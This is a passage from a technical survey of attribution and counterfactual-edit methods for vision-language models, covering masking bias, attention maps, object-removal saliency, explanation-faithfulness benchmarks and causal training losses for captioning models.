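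However, VTRACE doesn't recover the whole indirect effect. Yuan and colleagues blur parts of the picture while keeping the written reasoning fixed, and measure how likely the model is to produce the same text. Blurring the cap can change the internal vector for "badge", but the word "badge" stays in the prefix. Without the cap, the model might have written quite different reasoning, which these tests can't show.

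VTRACE scored about as well on insertion when the model's answer was wrong (0.636) as when it was right (0.644). This is desirable because an attribution method should explain errors too, and it confirms that a good score is not evidence that the model's answer is correct.

### When the patch changes the prediction

All these methods assume that when hiding a region lowers a word's probability, the cause is the loss of what the region showed. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which black squares led a classifier to report crosswords, examines how such errors affect attributions.

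The experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 slides filters over the picture and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so squares were blacked out rather than removed. ViT-S is a vision transformer, the type of encoder in most current VLMs. For ViT-S, every token was labelled with its position, and then the tokens for the hidden squares were deleted. The labels preserved the positions of the remaining tokens.

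ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, they mostly had little to do with the photograph. ViT-S's predictions were much more stable.

They then made LIME maps for ResNet-50, filling the hidden squares with eight different colours. Maps of the same photograph made with different colours were hardly more alike than random maps. They also removed the squares ranked highest by each of four maps: the classifier's own, one from a second copy trained from a different random start, one from the other type of classifier, and a random one. Removing these squares changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four maps, so this version of the deletion test didn't distinguish real explanations from random ones. For ViT-S, deleting the tokens ranked highest by its own map changed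 the most predictions, while using the random map changed few.

This casts some doubt on the RISE comparison, which used the same type of classifier and deleted pixels by setting them to a constant value. The methods got different scores, so the test measured something, but that may partly have been how strange each pattern of deleted pixels looked.

Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half their squares missing largely solved the problem, but the explanation then describes the retrained model, which may rely on different evidence from the original. Deleting tokens needs no retraining. Another option is to edit the object out realistically.

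Hidden regions probably affect modern VLMs less severely than ResNet-50, since ViT-S was much less affected even by black squares, and deleting tokens worked better still. In the closest test to captioning, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 MSCOCO photographs and used classifiers to list the objects in each picture. The transformer's labels for other objects changed less than ResNet's.

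Unlike a classifier with fixed labels, a captioning model can describe the patch that covers a removed region. In one of EAGLE's examples, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly answered that a photograph contained no truck. With the supposedly misleading region removed, it answered that there was a truck, partly hidden by "a large black shape" that someone seemed to have edited into the picture. EAGLE's tests count this as a correction, but the model may have changed its answer because the black shape suggested a hidden object, not because the removed region had misled it.

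Deleting tokens avoids the black shape but is less straightforward in a VLM. The researcher has to delete them before the encoder mixes information between patches, or the remaining vectors may still contain information about the hidden dog. The gap may also reveal the dog's outline. The researcher may also have to remove a wider area than the object covers if the model merges each two-by-two block of patches, as Qwen3-VL does.

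A useful control is to hide the same number of tokens elsewhere in the picture. *Find the Fungible* (2026) keeps the text fixed, hides the tokens that cover a named object from a VLM's later layers, and compares the loss with the loss from hiding equally many tokens over another object. The difference in loss is specific to the named object because both runs hide the same amount of the picture.

The result depends on the layer at which hiding begins. In a model with seven billion parameters, the extra loss faded around layer 16, although it persisted into later layers for questions about reading text. By then the model has probably copied much of what it needs into other vectors, so a small effect from late removal doesn't mean the object was unimportant. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removed all the image tokens instead. Removing them in early layers changed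 the output sharply, and the output came close to normal only when the tokens stayed until late layers.

### Explaining pictures that are already partly hidden

Sometimes the photograph itself contains an obstacle, such as a parked car in front of a bench. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) report in *Explanations for Occluded Images* that existing attribution methods do poorly on such pictures. One likely reason is that the obstacle splits the evidence into fragments on both sides of it, and the model may need several of them together.

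Their method, DeepCover, treats the classifier as a black box and applies a formal theory of causes. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes the model of causes that Chockler and co-workers later used. In this model, each pixel is either visible or hidden, and the outcome is whether the classifier still gives its original label. A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that preserves the label when all other pixels are hidden.

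The theory can count both poodles as causes, because hiding one changes nothing unless the other is hidden too. EAGLE's search for sufficient regions follows a similar idea, without the formal definitions.

Chockler and colleagues report that their method's explanations are much more accurate than those of existing tools on partly hidden objects, and about as good as the best on ordinary pictures. They tested classifiers, not captioning models. A similar method for captions could show which visible parts of the bench led to the word "bench", or whether the word depended on the car in front of it. It couldn't show what the hidden part of the bench would have contributed, because the photograph doesn't show it.

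### Why attention isn't dependence

Attention maps are popular because they look like attributions and take very little extra computation. The model computes its attention weights anyway, so one run is enough, while EAGLE needs several minutes for a caption. But a weight shows only how strongly the model draws on a vector, and the vector's effect also depends on what it contains. Suppose the model gives the grass a weight of 0.7 and the dog a weight of 0.3 when it produces the word "poodle". Suppose also that, at full weight, the grass vector would add 0.1 to the score for "poodle" and the dog vector would add 2.0. Their contributions are then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60. The map would highlight the grass, although the dog contributed more than eight times as much.

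A visual token's position can also mislead, because each token takes in information from the rest of the picture. High attention to a token over the grass might reflect information about the dog. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a different technique, which reads word scores directly from each visual token, but it also applies to attention. The paper also finds that maps for later words pick up patterns from earlier ones. Averaging several versions of the picture and subtracting the earlier words' pattern raised a measure of overlap with the named objects from 39.10 to 44.45 for Qwen2-VL-2B on MSCOCO captions.

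Attention still carries some information about dependence. Attention Rollout, one of the methods compared with VTRACE, combines attention weights across layers without changing the input. With only image regions removed, it averaged 0.58 on insertion and 0.41 on deletion over the six sets of questions. ReAGent, which replaces input tokens and records how the prediction changes, did worse on both, averaging 0.51 and 0.45. A removal-based method can therefore give a poorer map than attention does, for instance if it tries too few combinations or uses unsuitable replacements. But testing whether a word depends on the dog still requires hiding the dog and running the model again.

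## Edited pictures as explanations

Image editors can now remove the poodle from the photograph and leave what looks like an ordinary picture of a man in a field. Unlike a mask, this edit shows what a captioning model would write if the dog were not there. The two pictures and their captions form an explanation that a reader can check. If the caption changes from "a man training a black poodle" to "a man kneeling in a field", the reader can see that removing the poodle changed it.

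Realistic edits also make it easier to compare models with people. Someone who sees a black rectangle knows that something is missing and may try to guess what. After a good edit, the person and the model both describe what looks like a normal scene. However, the editor has to invent the new pixels, and its choices can also affect the descriptions.

### Removing one object at a time

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, used such edits to measure which objects matter most to a description. Their method, Counterfactual Semantic Saliency (CSS), needs only a model's written output, so it also works on commercial models whose insides are secret. It has four steps:

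1. GPT-4o lists the objects in a photograph, leaving out background such as sky, sea and ground.
2. A segmentation program, SAM3, outlines each object. Neighbouring objects with the same name become one, so candles arranged in a heart count as a single object. Anything that fills more than 30% of the picture drops out.
3. Google's image editor Nano Banana 2 removes one object and fills the gap. Each object gets its own edited copy of the photograph.
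4. The VLM describes the original five times and each edited copy five times, sampling its words at random.

Another program then turns every description into a vector that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the meanings diverge. The score for an object o is one minus the average similarity between the descriptions d of the original and the descriptions d′ of the copy without o:

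$$\text{CSS}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos(d_i, d'_k)$$

With N = 5, the average covers 25 pairs. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two descriptions of each picture, and that the photograph of the poodle also shows a bucket. These similarities are invented:

| Object removed | Similarities of the four pairs | Average | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 0.70, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
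| Bucket | 0.95, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The poodle matters more to the description than the bucket does. But the bucket's score of 0.10 may mean almost nothing, because two sets of descriptions of the same unedited picture would also differ a little. If their average similarity were 0.92, 0.08 of each score would come from ordinary variation in wording. CSS doesn't subtract this amount, which matters little for ranking the objects in one photograph but makes scores from different photographs or models hard to compare.

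### The most important object for people and for models

Wen and colleagues applied this to 307 photographs of complex everyday scenes, each with three to six removable objects, which gave 1,306 edited copies. They recruited 227 people to describe the pictures and kept 16,289 descriptions, about ten per picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same scene or was told that some pictures had been edited. The researchers gave people and models the same instructions, to guess in one sentence what was happening and leave out objects that didn't help explain it.

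Wen and colleagues measured how well people agree on the most important object in a scene. They used five people's descriptions of each picture to identify that object, then checked whether the remaining people's descriptions picked out the same one. The descriptions matched in 73% of scenes for people and in 57% to 65% for the 19 VLMs, which were compared with the same five people. Choosing an object at random would match in about 25% of scenes, given how many objects each had.

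The ranking of all the objects gave a similar result. Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.58 between the two groups of people and 0.37 to 0.51 between the models and people. The two groups of people therefore ordered about 79% of pairs the same way, and the models matched the human order for about 69% to 76% of pairs.

With 307 scenes, the difference between the human score of 73% and the best model's 65% has a z of about 2.1, just above the usual threshold for significance. The worst model's gap is more certain, with a z of about 4.2. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the human score comes from comparing two small crowds, and averaging over a crowd smooths out individual habits, while five descriptions from one model all share that model's habits. A single person might also score below 73%,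 and pooling descriptions from five different models would be a fairer comparison.

Wen and colleagues took several descriptions from each model because agreement with people fell when seven open models wrote just one description of each picture by greedy search. They conclude that imitating the range of human descriptions requires variety. The improvement could also come from averaging 25 comparisons, which gives a steadier score than relying on one.

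Models and people also differed in which properties of an object mattered. Across the edited copies, an object's size, closeness to the centre and visual contrast predicted its score more strongly for models, while whether it was a person predicted the score more strongly for people. The weaker correlations for people may arise because human descriptions vary more, but that variation would weaken every correlation, so it wouldn't explain the stronger one.

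Wen and colleagues name reliance on size as the main reason models disagree with people. Across the 19 models, those that relied on size more than people did tended to agree with people less (correlation −0.61, one-tailed p = 0.021). This evidence is suggestive, because they tested four such factors and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The other three factors had p-values between 0.13 and 0.34.

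### What a low score can hide

In one photograph with a fishing rod and a white bird, people's descriptions changed most when the rod was missing. Without it, "fishing equipment" became "a bunch of trash". None of the 19 models ranked the rod first.

Wen and colleagues offer two explanations for this. One is that the bird takes up far more of the picture, so removing it had more effect on the models. The other is that the models could often still infer from the remaining objects that someone had been fishing, or even described the rod as if it were still there.

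A model that never used the fishing rod, one that sensibly inferred fishing from other equipment, and one that hallucinated the rod could all get the same low score, because the score depends only on how much the description changed. If a model keeps naming an object after it is removed, that object looks unimportant. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the descriptions or ask the model whether the object is present, as in the paired questions before and after a removal.

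Similarity scores can also miss small factual errors. "A man training a black poodle" and "a man training a brown poodle" would get a high similarity score even if one were false. Lee and Hwang's measure had a similar weakness with the cat of the wrong colour. CSS is therefore better for finding which objects affect the gist of a description than for checking its details.

The method is also limited because it leaves out background and very large objects. It therefore misses most of the scenery that caused many of the errors in earlier experiments, and it would probably never test whether the river made BLIP write "man".

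For one small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, Wen and colleagues compared CSS with three kinds of map based on attention or gradients. The average τ ranged from −0.34 to −0.24. A random map would average about zero, so these maps tended to rank the objects in the opposite order to CSS. Wen and colleagues treat this as a failure of the maps but don't explain the negative sign. The maps also recorded each object's highest value for any word in the description, including words like "of", so they didn't measure quite the same thing as CSS.

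### Editing the reason that a model gives

Edits can also test the reasons a model gives for its answers. For example, if a model identifies a sport as rugby and cites the oval ball, a researcher can change the ball to see whether the answer changes.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automated this test. A VLM answers a question about a photograph and explains its answer. A language model identifies the visual feature that the explanation relies on and writes an instruction to change it. An image editor makes the change, and the VLM answers and explains again. A language model acting as judge then scores the new answer and the new explanation 0 or 1 for whether each fits the edit. The consistency score is the product of the two, so the VLM passes only if both fit.

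On 120 questions about everyday photographs, the average consistency score was 43.5% for Llama 3.2 (11B), 50.4% for Pixtral, 55.6% for InternVL3, 55.9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first version's rule was too strict because it assumed that changing a feature the model called decisive must change the output in a predictable way. A model may correctly identify a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, but a car without headlights is still a car. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) relaxed the rule. The unchanged answer "car" can now pass if the rest of the picture still supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the missing headlights.

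The newer benchmark has 300 questions, of which 160 are about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about the positions and directions of objects in space. Each test makes up to two edits, one after the other. The first two columns of results are for a single edit, and the last averages over the sequence:

| Model | Answer fits (%) | Explanation fits (%) | Both fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 58 | 50 | 47 |
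| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 46 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 65 | 51 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62 | 55 | 51 |
| GLM-4.6V | 67 | 62 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 61 | 60 |

All six models date from 2024 or 2025. Every one did worst on the spatial questions, where between 22% and 43% of tests passed. Ding and colleagues chose questions likely to be sensitive to edits, so these figures don't estimate how often explanations fail in everyday use.

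In some failures, the model changes neither its answer nor its reason after the edit. In one example, the editor replaced the strings of a racket with a solid surface like a paddle's, and the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings. In another, the editor replaced an oval ball with a round football, and the model again answered "rugby" and cited the oval ball. The answer might be defensible, since the ball was still on a kicking tee, but the reason was false.

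In other failures, the answer fits the edited picture but the explanation cites something that is no longer there. In the table, Gemma's answers fitted in 62% of tests with one edit and its explanations in only 46%, so this must have happened in at least 16% of them. The answer and explanation can also both fit. When an edit gave a domestic shorthair cat the dark face and ears of a Siamese, the model changed its answer to Siamese and cited the new markings.

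### What passing the test means

Ding and colleagues say that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency. Suppose a model cites headlights as its reason for answering "car", then cites the tyres after the headlights are removed. It passes, but the headlights may never have affected its answer. Finding out would require measuring the total effect that removing them has on the word "car", which the benchmark doesn't do.

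A failed test alone also can't show whether the fault lies in how the model sees or in how it explains itself. When the model kept describing an oval ball, its second explanation didn't match the picture. It may have given a false reason the first time, or it may have failed to see the new ball properly, much as models failed to notice a dog's fifth leg.

The scores also depend on which language model chooses the features and judges the replies. In the 2025 paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did both and 55.5% when Qwen3-235B did, with the same image editor. Ding and colleagues recommend using the more powerful language model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have scored Gemini 2.5 Flash too highly because the two models are closely related. In the 2026 version, replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2 lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by six to eight points, more than its three-point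 lead over GLM-4.6V. Switching the image editor changed scores by only about one point. The benchmark therefore gives stronger evidence that all the models often fail than that any one of them fails least.

To check the automated scores, two people judged 128 of the edits. Both could score 100 of them, and they agreed on 88 of those. The automated scores matched one person's on 86 of the same 100 edits and the other's on 99 of the 112 that this person could score, so they matched people's scores about as often as the two people's scores matched each other. Five complete runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 57.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

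### Whether the editor changed something else

The judge in these tests reads the editing instruction but doesn't see the picture. If the editor was supposed to turn a traffic light green but left it red, a model that correctly reported a red light would fail. If the editor also changed the road, that could alter an answer unrelated to the light.

The 2025 paper listed unintended changes as a problem still to solve. For *EDCT-Bench*, a program compares the two pictures and accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels in the target region changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. The second limit is so loose that, if the target fills a tenth of the picture, an edit could pass with changes elsewhere covering almost 27% of the picture, nearly three times the target's area. But the two people agreed with the program in 90% and 95% of cases about which edits were valid, so large accidental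 changes may be uncommon.

Wen and colleagues asked 14 people to check their object removals, with two people assigned to each picture. If either objected, the researchers rechecked the picture and discarded it if the removal had failed. They asked the checkers only whether the object was gone, not whether the new background looked natural or anything else had changed. The check therefore can't establish the paper's claim that neither people nor models noticed signs of editing.

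Unintended changes could also affect the finding about size. Removing a large object means generating more new pixels, and faint flaws that people overlook may affect a model's description. Merlo and colleagues replaced laptops with other laptops, which is a useful control for this kind of problem. If a CSS study did the same with large and small objects, any shift in the descriptions would show how much of the effect comes from the editing itself.

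### Using edits to look inside a model

Edits can also help find where a model processes a particular detail. An older method adds noise to the whole picture and tests which parts of the model can restore the right answer, but noise damages an object's colour, shape and position all at once. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) changes only one of these at a time, for example by turning a red object green.

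The researchers used 12,647 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the object red?", with LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They used a segmentation program to confine each edit to the right region and inspected the results by hand. They still rejected about 10% because the edit had failed or spread beyond the target. They then kept only the questions for which the edit changed the model's answer.

Next, they ran the model on the edited picture but replaced some of its internal vectors, one layer at a time, with those saved from the original. If restoring the vectors at a layer raised the score for the original answer, that layer carried information about the changed detail. Both models linked the picture's objects to the words of the question fairly early, at around layers 5 to 10 of the language model, and did the same for colours, materials and relations between objects at around layers 9 to 15.

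These results cover only edits that showed up in the models' descriptions. Wang and colleagues excluded cases where a model still described an object as red after an edit turned it green, so the results can't show where the information gets lost in those cases.

They also disabled attention heads, small units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights, one at a time on unedited pictures to find which ones helped or hurt the answers. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised LLaVA's accuracy from 84.72% to 89.48% on the questions used to choose them. On POPE, a separate set of questions about whether objects are present, accuracy rose by only about one to two points. The larger gain is probably partly due to choosing and testing the heads on the same questions.

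### Which edit makes a good explanation

Many different edits would remove "black poodle" from a caption and, as with the grass and the brown poodle, each answers a different question.

A common way to choose is to look for the smallest edit that works. Algorithms for image classifiers often do this by minimising a cost with two parts:

$$\text{cost} = (p - p_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_{\text{pixels}} |I' - I|$$

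Here p is the probability of the desired label for the edited picture I′, p_t is the target probability, and the sum adds up how much each pixel changed from the original I. The constant λ sets how heavily changes are penalized.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier labels a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, the target probability for "helicopter" is 1, and λ is 0.01. Faint changes adding up to 2 raise the probability to 0.60, for a loss of (1 − 0.60)² + 0.01 × 2 = 0.18. Drawing clear rotor blades requires changes adding up to 40 and raises the probability to 0.95, for a loss of about 0.40. The algorithm selects the faint changes because their loss is lower, although a viewer might not see them.

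Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to edit such pictures themselves. In the main experiment, 42 computer science students each used a simple drawing tool to edit 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabelled, to help it label them correctly. The students were told both the wrong label and the right one. In a pilot study, five more students did the same for 30 drawings of objects, including the helicopter. The researchers compared the students' edits with those of four algorithms.

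People drew the missing rotor blades. More generally, they turned the picture into a clear example of the right category. Their edits to the digits were larger than those of three of the four algorithms, while the fourth, Revise, made changes about as large as people's or larger. Half of the students working on digits were told to make the smallest possible change. They made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the algorithms designed to make small changes. On average, the classifier gave the right label a probability of 94% for the digits people edited, compared with 33% to 66% for the digits the algorithms edited.

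Some of this difference may come from the task. The students couldn't run the classifier to see whether a small change was enough, so a large correction was the safe choice. A drawing tool is also poorly suited to making faint changes across a whole picture. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations based on typical examples, but the students only edited pictures and didn't choose between explanations. The experiment also didn't test which kind of explanation would help someone predict the classifier's next mistake.

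The smallest edit that removes "poodle" from a caption might be a pattern of noise that no reader could interpret. Changing the dog's curly coat to a smooth one is a larger edit, but it shows something about what the model uses. An edit can also change too much. Turning the dog into a ball changes its shape, texture, colour and size together, so the new caption doesn't show which of these mattered.

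The students also added pixels more often than they erased them. CSS only removes things, so it can't produce an explanation like "the model would have recognised a helicopter if it had rotor blades."

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that explains in words why a photographed bird doesn't belong to another species. Its explanations name something the bird lacks, as in "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." The system collects phrases that describe the other species, uses a separate model to find the phrase that fits the photograph worst, and negates it. With the better of two such models, 7.37% of the chosen phrases appeared in human descriptions of the photographed bird, so the bird probably did have those features. The rate was 16.26% when phrases were picked at random.

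Hendricks and colleagues considered changing the wings in the photograph instead, but found realistic edits too difficult at the time. They also said their sentences weren't meant to reflect how the classifier arrives at its label. A sentence about black wings may correctly describe the difference between two species even if the classifier tells them apart by their beaks. With a current image editor, a researcher could make the wings black and see whether the classifier's label changes.

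## Training a captioning model to stop naming what is hidden

Masked pictures can also be used to train captioning models. If a model names a poodle that a black patch covers, training can make "poodle" less probable for the masked picture while keeping it probable for the original. Cao and colleagues did this with ClipCap, BLIP and BLIP2, in the fullest attempt so far to change captioning itself in this way. They trained the models to increase either the total effect (TE) or the natural direct effect (NDE), two measures of how much a word depends on the picture.

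### Preparing the pictures

The method needs photographs with labelled boxes. Flickr30k Entities has 31,783 photographs and about 276,000 boxes. Cao and colleagues used roughly 29,000 of the photographs for training and 1,000 for testing, and they prepared MSCOCO in a similar way. For each training example, they masked the boxes for one phrase, as with the black poodle, and had the captioning model describe the masked photograph.

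The method saves work because nobody has to write a correct caption for the masked picture. But this also means the model is never trained on a good description of a masked picture, so it learns what to leave out but not what to write instead.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from the original photographs and human captions as usual, for ten passes through the data with ClipCap and BLIP and five with BLIP2. The second stage lasts two more passes and adds one of the new losses to the ordinary one:

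$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TE or NDE}}$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the human caption. The constant α is very close to 1. For BLIP on Flickr30k it is 0.991, so the new loss has a weight of 0.009.

### What the two losses reward

Let w be one token of the chosen phrase, S the human caption and S\* the model's caption for the masked picture, which has L\* tokens. As before, I is the original picture and I\* the masked one. The two losses for that token are

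$$\ell_{\text{TE}} = -\Big[\log p(w \mid I, S_{<w}) - \frac{1}{L^*}\sum_{i=1}^{L^*} \log p(w \mid I^*, S^*_{<i})\Big]$$

$$\ell_{\text{NDE}} = -\frac{1}{L^*}\sum_{i=1}^{L^*}\Big[\log p(w \mid I, S^*_{<i}) - \log p(w \mid I^*, S^*_{<i})\Big]$$

The last term is the same in both losses and penalises the model for giving "poodle" a high probability at any point in the caption of the masked picture. Both losses also reward "poodle" when the model is given the original picture, but TE pairs that picture with the words before "poodle" in the human caption, while NDE pairs it with the words the model wrote for the masked picture.

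Suppose the caption for the masked picture begins "A man in a field with a", and consider just two positions in it. The probabilities of "poodle" are invented:

| Words so far | Original picture | Masked picture |
|---|---|---|
| "A man in a field with a" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "A man in a" | 0.002 | 0.001 |

If "poodle" has a probability of 0.60 in its proper place in the human caption, the TE loss is −[ln 0.60 − (ln 0.10 + ln 0.001)/2] = −4.09. The NDE loss is −[ln(0.40/0.10) + ln(0.002/0.001)]/2 = −1.04. Much of the TE loss's larger magnitude comes from the second position, where "poodle" is grammatically awkward.

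The ordinary loss already rewards "poodle" when the dog is visible, so TE adds only the penalty on the masked picture. A model could reduce this penalty by learning never to write "poodle" after "A man in a field with a", even when the dog is visible. This would not reduce the NDE loss, because the probability of "poodle" would fall for both pictures and the difference would stay the same. The NDE loss falls only if the model responds differently to the two pictures, which is a good reason to expect NDE to work better than TE.

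Neither loss has a lower limit, whereas the ordinary loss can't go below zero. Each time the model makes "poodle" ten times less probable throughout the masked caption, the loss falls by another 2.30, however improbable the word already was. With equal weights, the model could reduce the total loss more by making a few words ever less probable than by describing photographs well, which is probably why the new loss needs such a small weight. At a weight of 0.009, a tenfold reduction in a word's probability lowers the total loss by about 0.02, roughly as much as raising the probability of one word in a human caption from 0.60 to 0.61.

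The penalty also pushes hardest when the model is already least likely to write the word. A model computes a raw score for each word and turns the scores into probabilities. This penalty pushes a word's score down with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the word's probability. In the table, that is 0.90 where the model might write "poodle" and 0.999 where it almost certainly wouldn't. A penalty of −log(1 − p) would push with a strength of p instead, or 0.10 and 0.001, and would fade as the word became unlikely.

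### When the masked caption is itself wrong

The caption for the masked picture comes from a model that hallucinates, so it may well say "A man with a black poodle in a field". Cao and colleagues explain that training on such captions isn't harmful, because the method never rewards the model for writing them. It only takes prefixes from each caption and, at each prefix, lowers the probability of the masked phrase. If the model did hallucinate the poodle, one of those prefixes is "A man with a", which is where the probability needs to fall.

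They add that the penalty is larger when the phrase is more probable. The value of the loss does increase, but the push becomes weaker, as the example shows.

Training does not directly penalize false words other than the masked phrase. If the mask covers a bicycle and the model writes "A man sitting on a bench" for a picture with no man, training lowers the probability of "bicycle" but does not directly lower that of "man". The model can make fewer such errors only if training more generally changes how it uses the picture.

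### Results on masked pictures

These are the percentages of captions that named the masked phrase:

| Model and dataset | Standard training | With TE | With NDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, Flickr30k | 20.45 | 19.78 | 19.64 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 12.14 | 10.23 | 9.53 |
| BLIP2, Flickr30k | 8.01 | 7.61 | 7.51 |
| ClipCap, MSCOCO | 64.05 | 63.58 | 63.04 |
| BLIP, MSCOCO | 33.70 | 31.10 | 30.43 |
| BLIP2, MSCOCO | 30.28 | 29.60 | 29.26 |

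Both losses lowered the rate in every row, and NDE always lowered it slightly more than TE. BLIP improved most. Training with NDE removed about a fifth of BLIP's errors on Flickr30k and a tenth on MSCOCO, but only 6% and 3% of BLIP2's. BLIP2 may have improved less because training changes only the small network between its fixed encoder and language model.

Cao and colleagues don't say how many masked captions each percentage is based on. Two of their Flickr30k rates are 8.01% and 8.02%, which is possible only with more than 5,000 captions, assuming the same test set for both. If each dataset had 5,000 captions, the standard error formula from the gender experiment would give BLIP's gains from NDE a z of 4.2 on Flickr30k and 3.5 on MSCOCO, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. BLIP2's gains would have a z of about 1, and reaching the threshold would take about 15,000 to 22,000 captions.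 Every row improved, which is some evidence that the smaller gains are real too.

The gains may not all come from the new losses. The retrained models had two more passes through the data, and it isn't clear whether the standard models were trained as much. But when α was varied for BLIP2, the rate fell as the new loss was given more weight, which is some evidence that the loss itself helps.

The drop from 20.45% to 19.64% for ClipCap on Flickr30k is harder to explain. The weight for its NDE loss appears to have been 0.00000001, smaller than the rounding error of the single-precision numbers common in this kind of training. If that figure isn't a misprint, the penalty can hardly have caused the drop.

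The method of choosing words affects the rate as much as the training does. When Cao and colleagues switched the standard BLIP from beam search, which the table uses, to nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most probable ones, its rate on Flickr30k fell from 12.14% to 8.51%. That is lower than the rate for BLIP with NDE under beam search. Sampling gives the model no new information about the picture, so it probably just made the wording more varied and less likely to match the masked phrase. NDE still helped when both versions used nucleus sampling, lowering the rate to 6.80%.

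The measure uses the visible-only standard, so even a justified inference counts as an error if it names the masked phrase. In one printed example, the mask hides a giant pair of scissors in a man's hands. The retrained BLIP2 wrote "A man with glasses and a plaid shirt", while a version trained differently wrote "A man holding a large object". If the man's pose clearly shows that he is holding something, the second caption is more useful, and the new losses may discourage captions like it.

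### Original pictures and human ratings

The extra training hardly affected descriptions of original pictures. Cao and colleagues measured this with CIDEr, which compares a caption with several human ones and gives more weight to distinctive words. With NDE, BLIP's score rose from 95.40 to 95.45 on Flickr30k and from 153.39 to 153.73 on MSCOCO. All three models' scores changed by less than 3%.

They also found that giving the new losses more weight did not significantly reduce the quality of BLIP2's captions for original pictures, so it is unclear why most of their final weights are so small. Heavier weights may harm captions of masked pictures, which this quality measure doesn't cover.

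For the human evaluation, they took 50 photographs from each dataset and a masked version of each. Three people with degrees in English rated the captions from 0 to 2 for faithfulness to the picture and for overall quality, without knowing which model had produced them. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Faithfulness, Flickr30k | Standard | With TE | With NDE |
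|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, masked pictures | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.873 |
| BLIP2, masked pictures | 0.807 | 0.867 | 0.860 |
| BLIP, original pictures | 1.433 | 1.447 | 1.473 |
| BLIP2, original pictures | 1.473 | 1.520 | 1.533 |

The raters preferred the retrained versions throughout, but by small margins. If the average ratings of pictures had a standard deviation of 0.6, for instance, the difference between the means of two sets of 50 would have a standard error of 0.12, about the size of BLIP's gain from NDE. The gap between masked and original pictures is much larger. Even after training with NDE, BLIP's captions scored 0.873 on masked pictures, compared with 1.433 for standard BLIP on the originals, so avoiding one phrase evidently does not make the rest of the caption accurate.

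### Pictures without a black patch

A model trained on images masked with black rectangles might learn a rule that applies only to black rectangles. To test this, Cao and colleagues used an image generator to put other objects into the masked regions. The printed examples show mixed results. When the generator put a broom behind a camera, BLIP produced a caption about a person cleaning the floor, while the version with TE or NDE generated "A camera with a broom on top of it." But for a picture of a boy swinging a baseball bat, BLIP2 and both retrained versions produced captions that included a frisbee both with the mask and after the edit.

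A larger test used *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023), a dataset of 17,410 pairs of captioned pictures. To make each pair, a language model replaces one noun in an MSCOCO caption, for example changing "remote" to "toy" in "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand". An image generator then draws a picture for each caption, using a technique that keeps the two pictures alike. Both pictures are generated, so this test differs from inpainting, which edits a photograph.

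BLIP2's rate on this dataset fell from 8.17% to 7.87% with NDE when the model had trained on MSCOCO, and from 7.96% to 7.33% when it had trained on the generated pictures. These reductions are small compared with the errors in the dataset. When Le and colleagues asked annotators which of the two captions fitted each picture generated from the altered caption, the annotators chose the original caption 18.43% of the time and said that both fitted another 3.56% of the time. If the score treats the original noun as the forbidden phrase, it counts some correct captions as hallucinations. Cao and colleagues call the dataset limited in quality and say it lacks realistic combinations of objects.

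NDE had a similar effect on another dataset, lowering BLIP2's rate from 6.37% to 6.02% when the model described masked Flickr30k pictures after training on MSCOCO.

### Whether phrases trace back to the right regions

Cao and colleagues also claim that their training makes models more interpretable, by which they mean that each phrase depends mainly on the image region it describes. To test this, they took a phrase such as "little girl" and compared its correct region with four random regions of the same size. They ranked the five regions by how much each contributed to the phrase and counted a success when the correct region came first. Random ranking would succeed 20% of the time.

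For the ranking they used a method that Schwab and Karlen (2019) introduced in *CXPlain*. It defines the importance of a region i as the increase in the model's loss when that region is missing:

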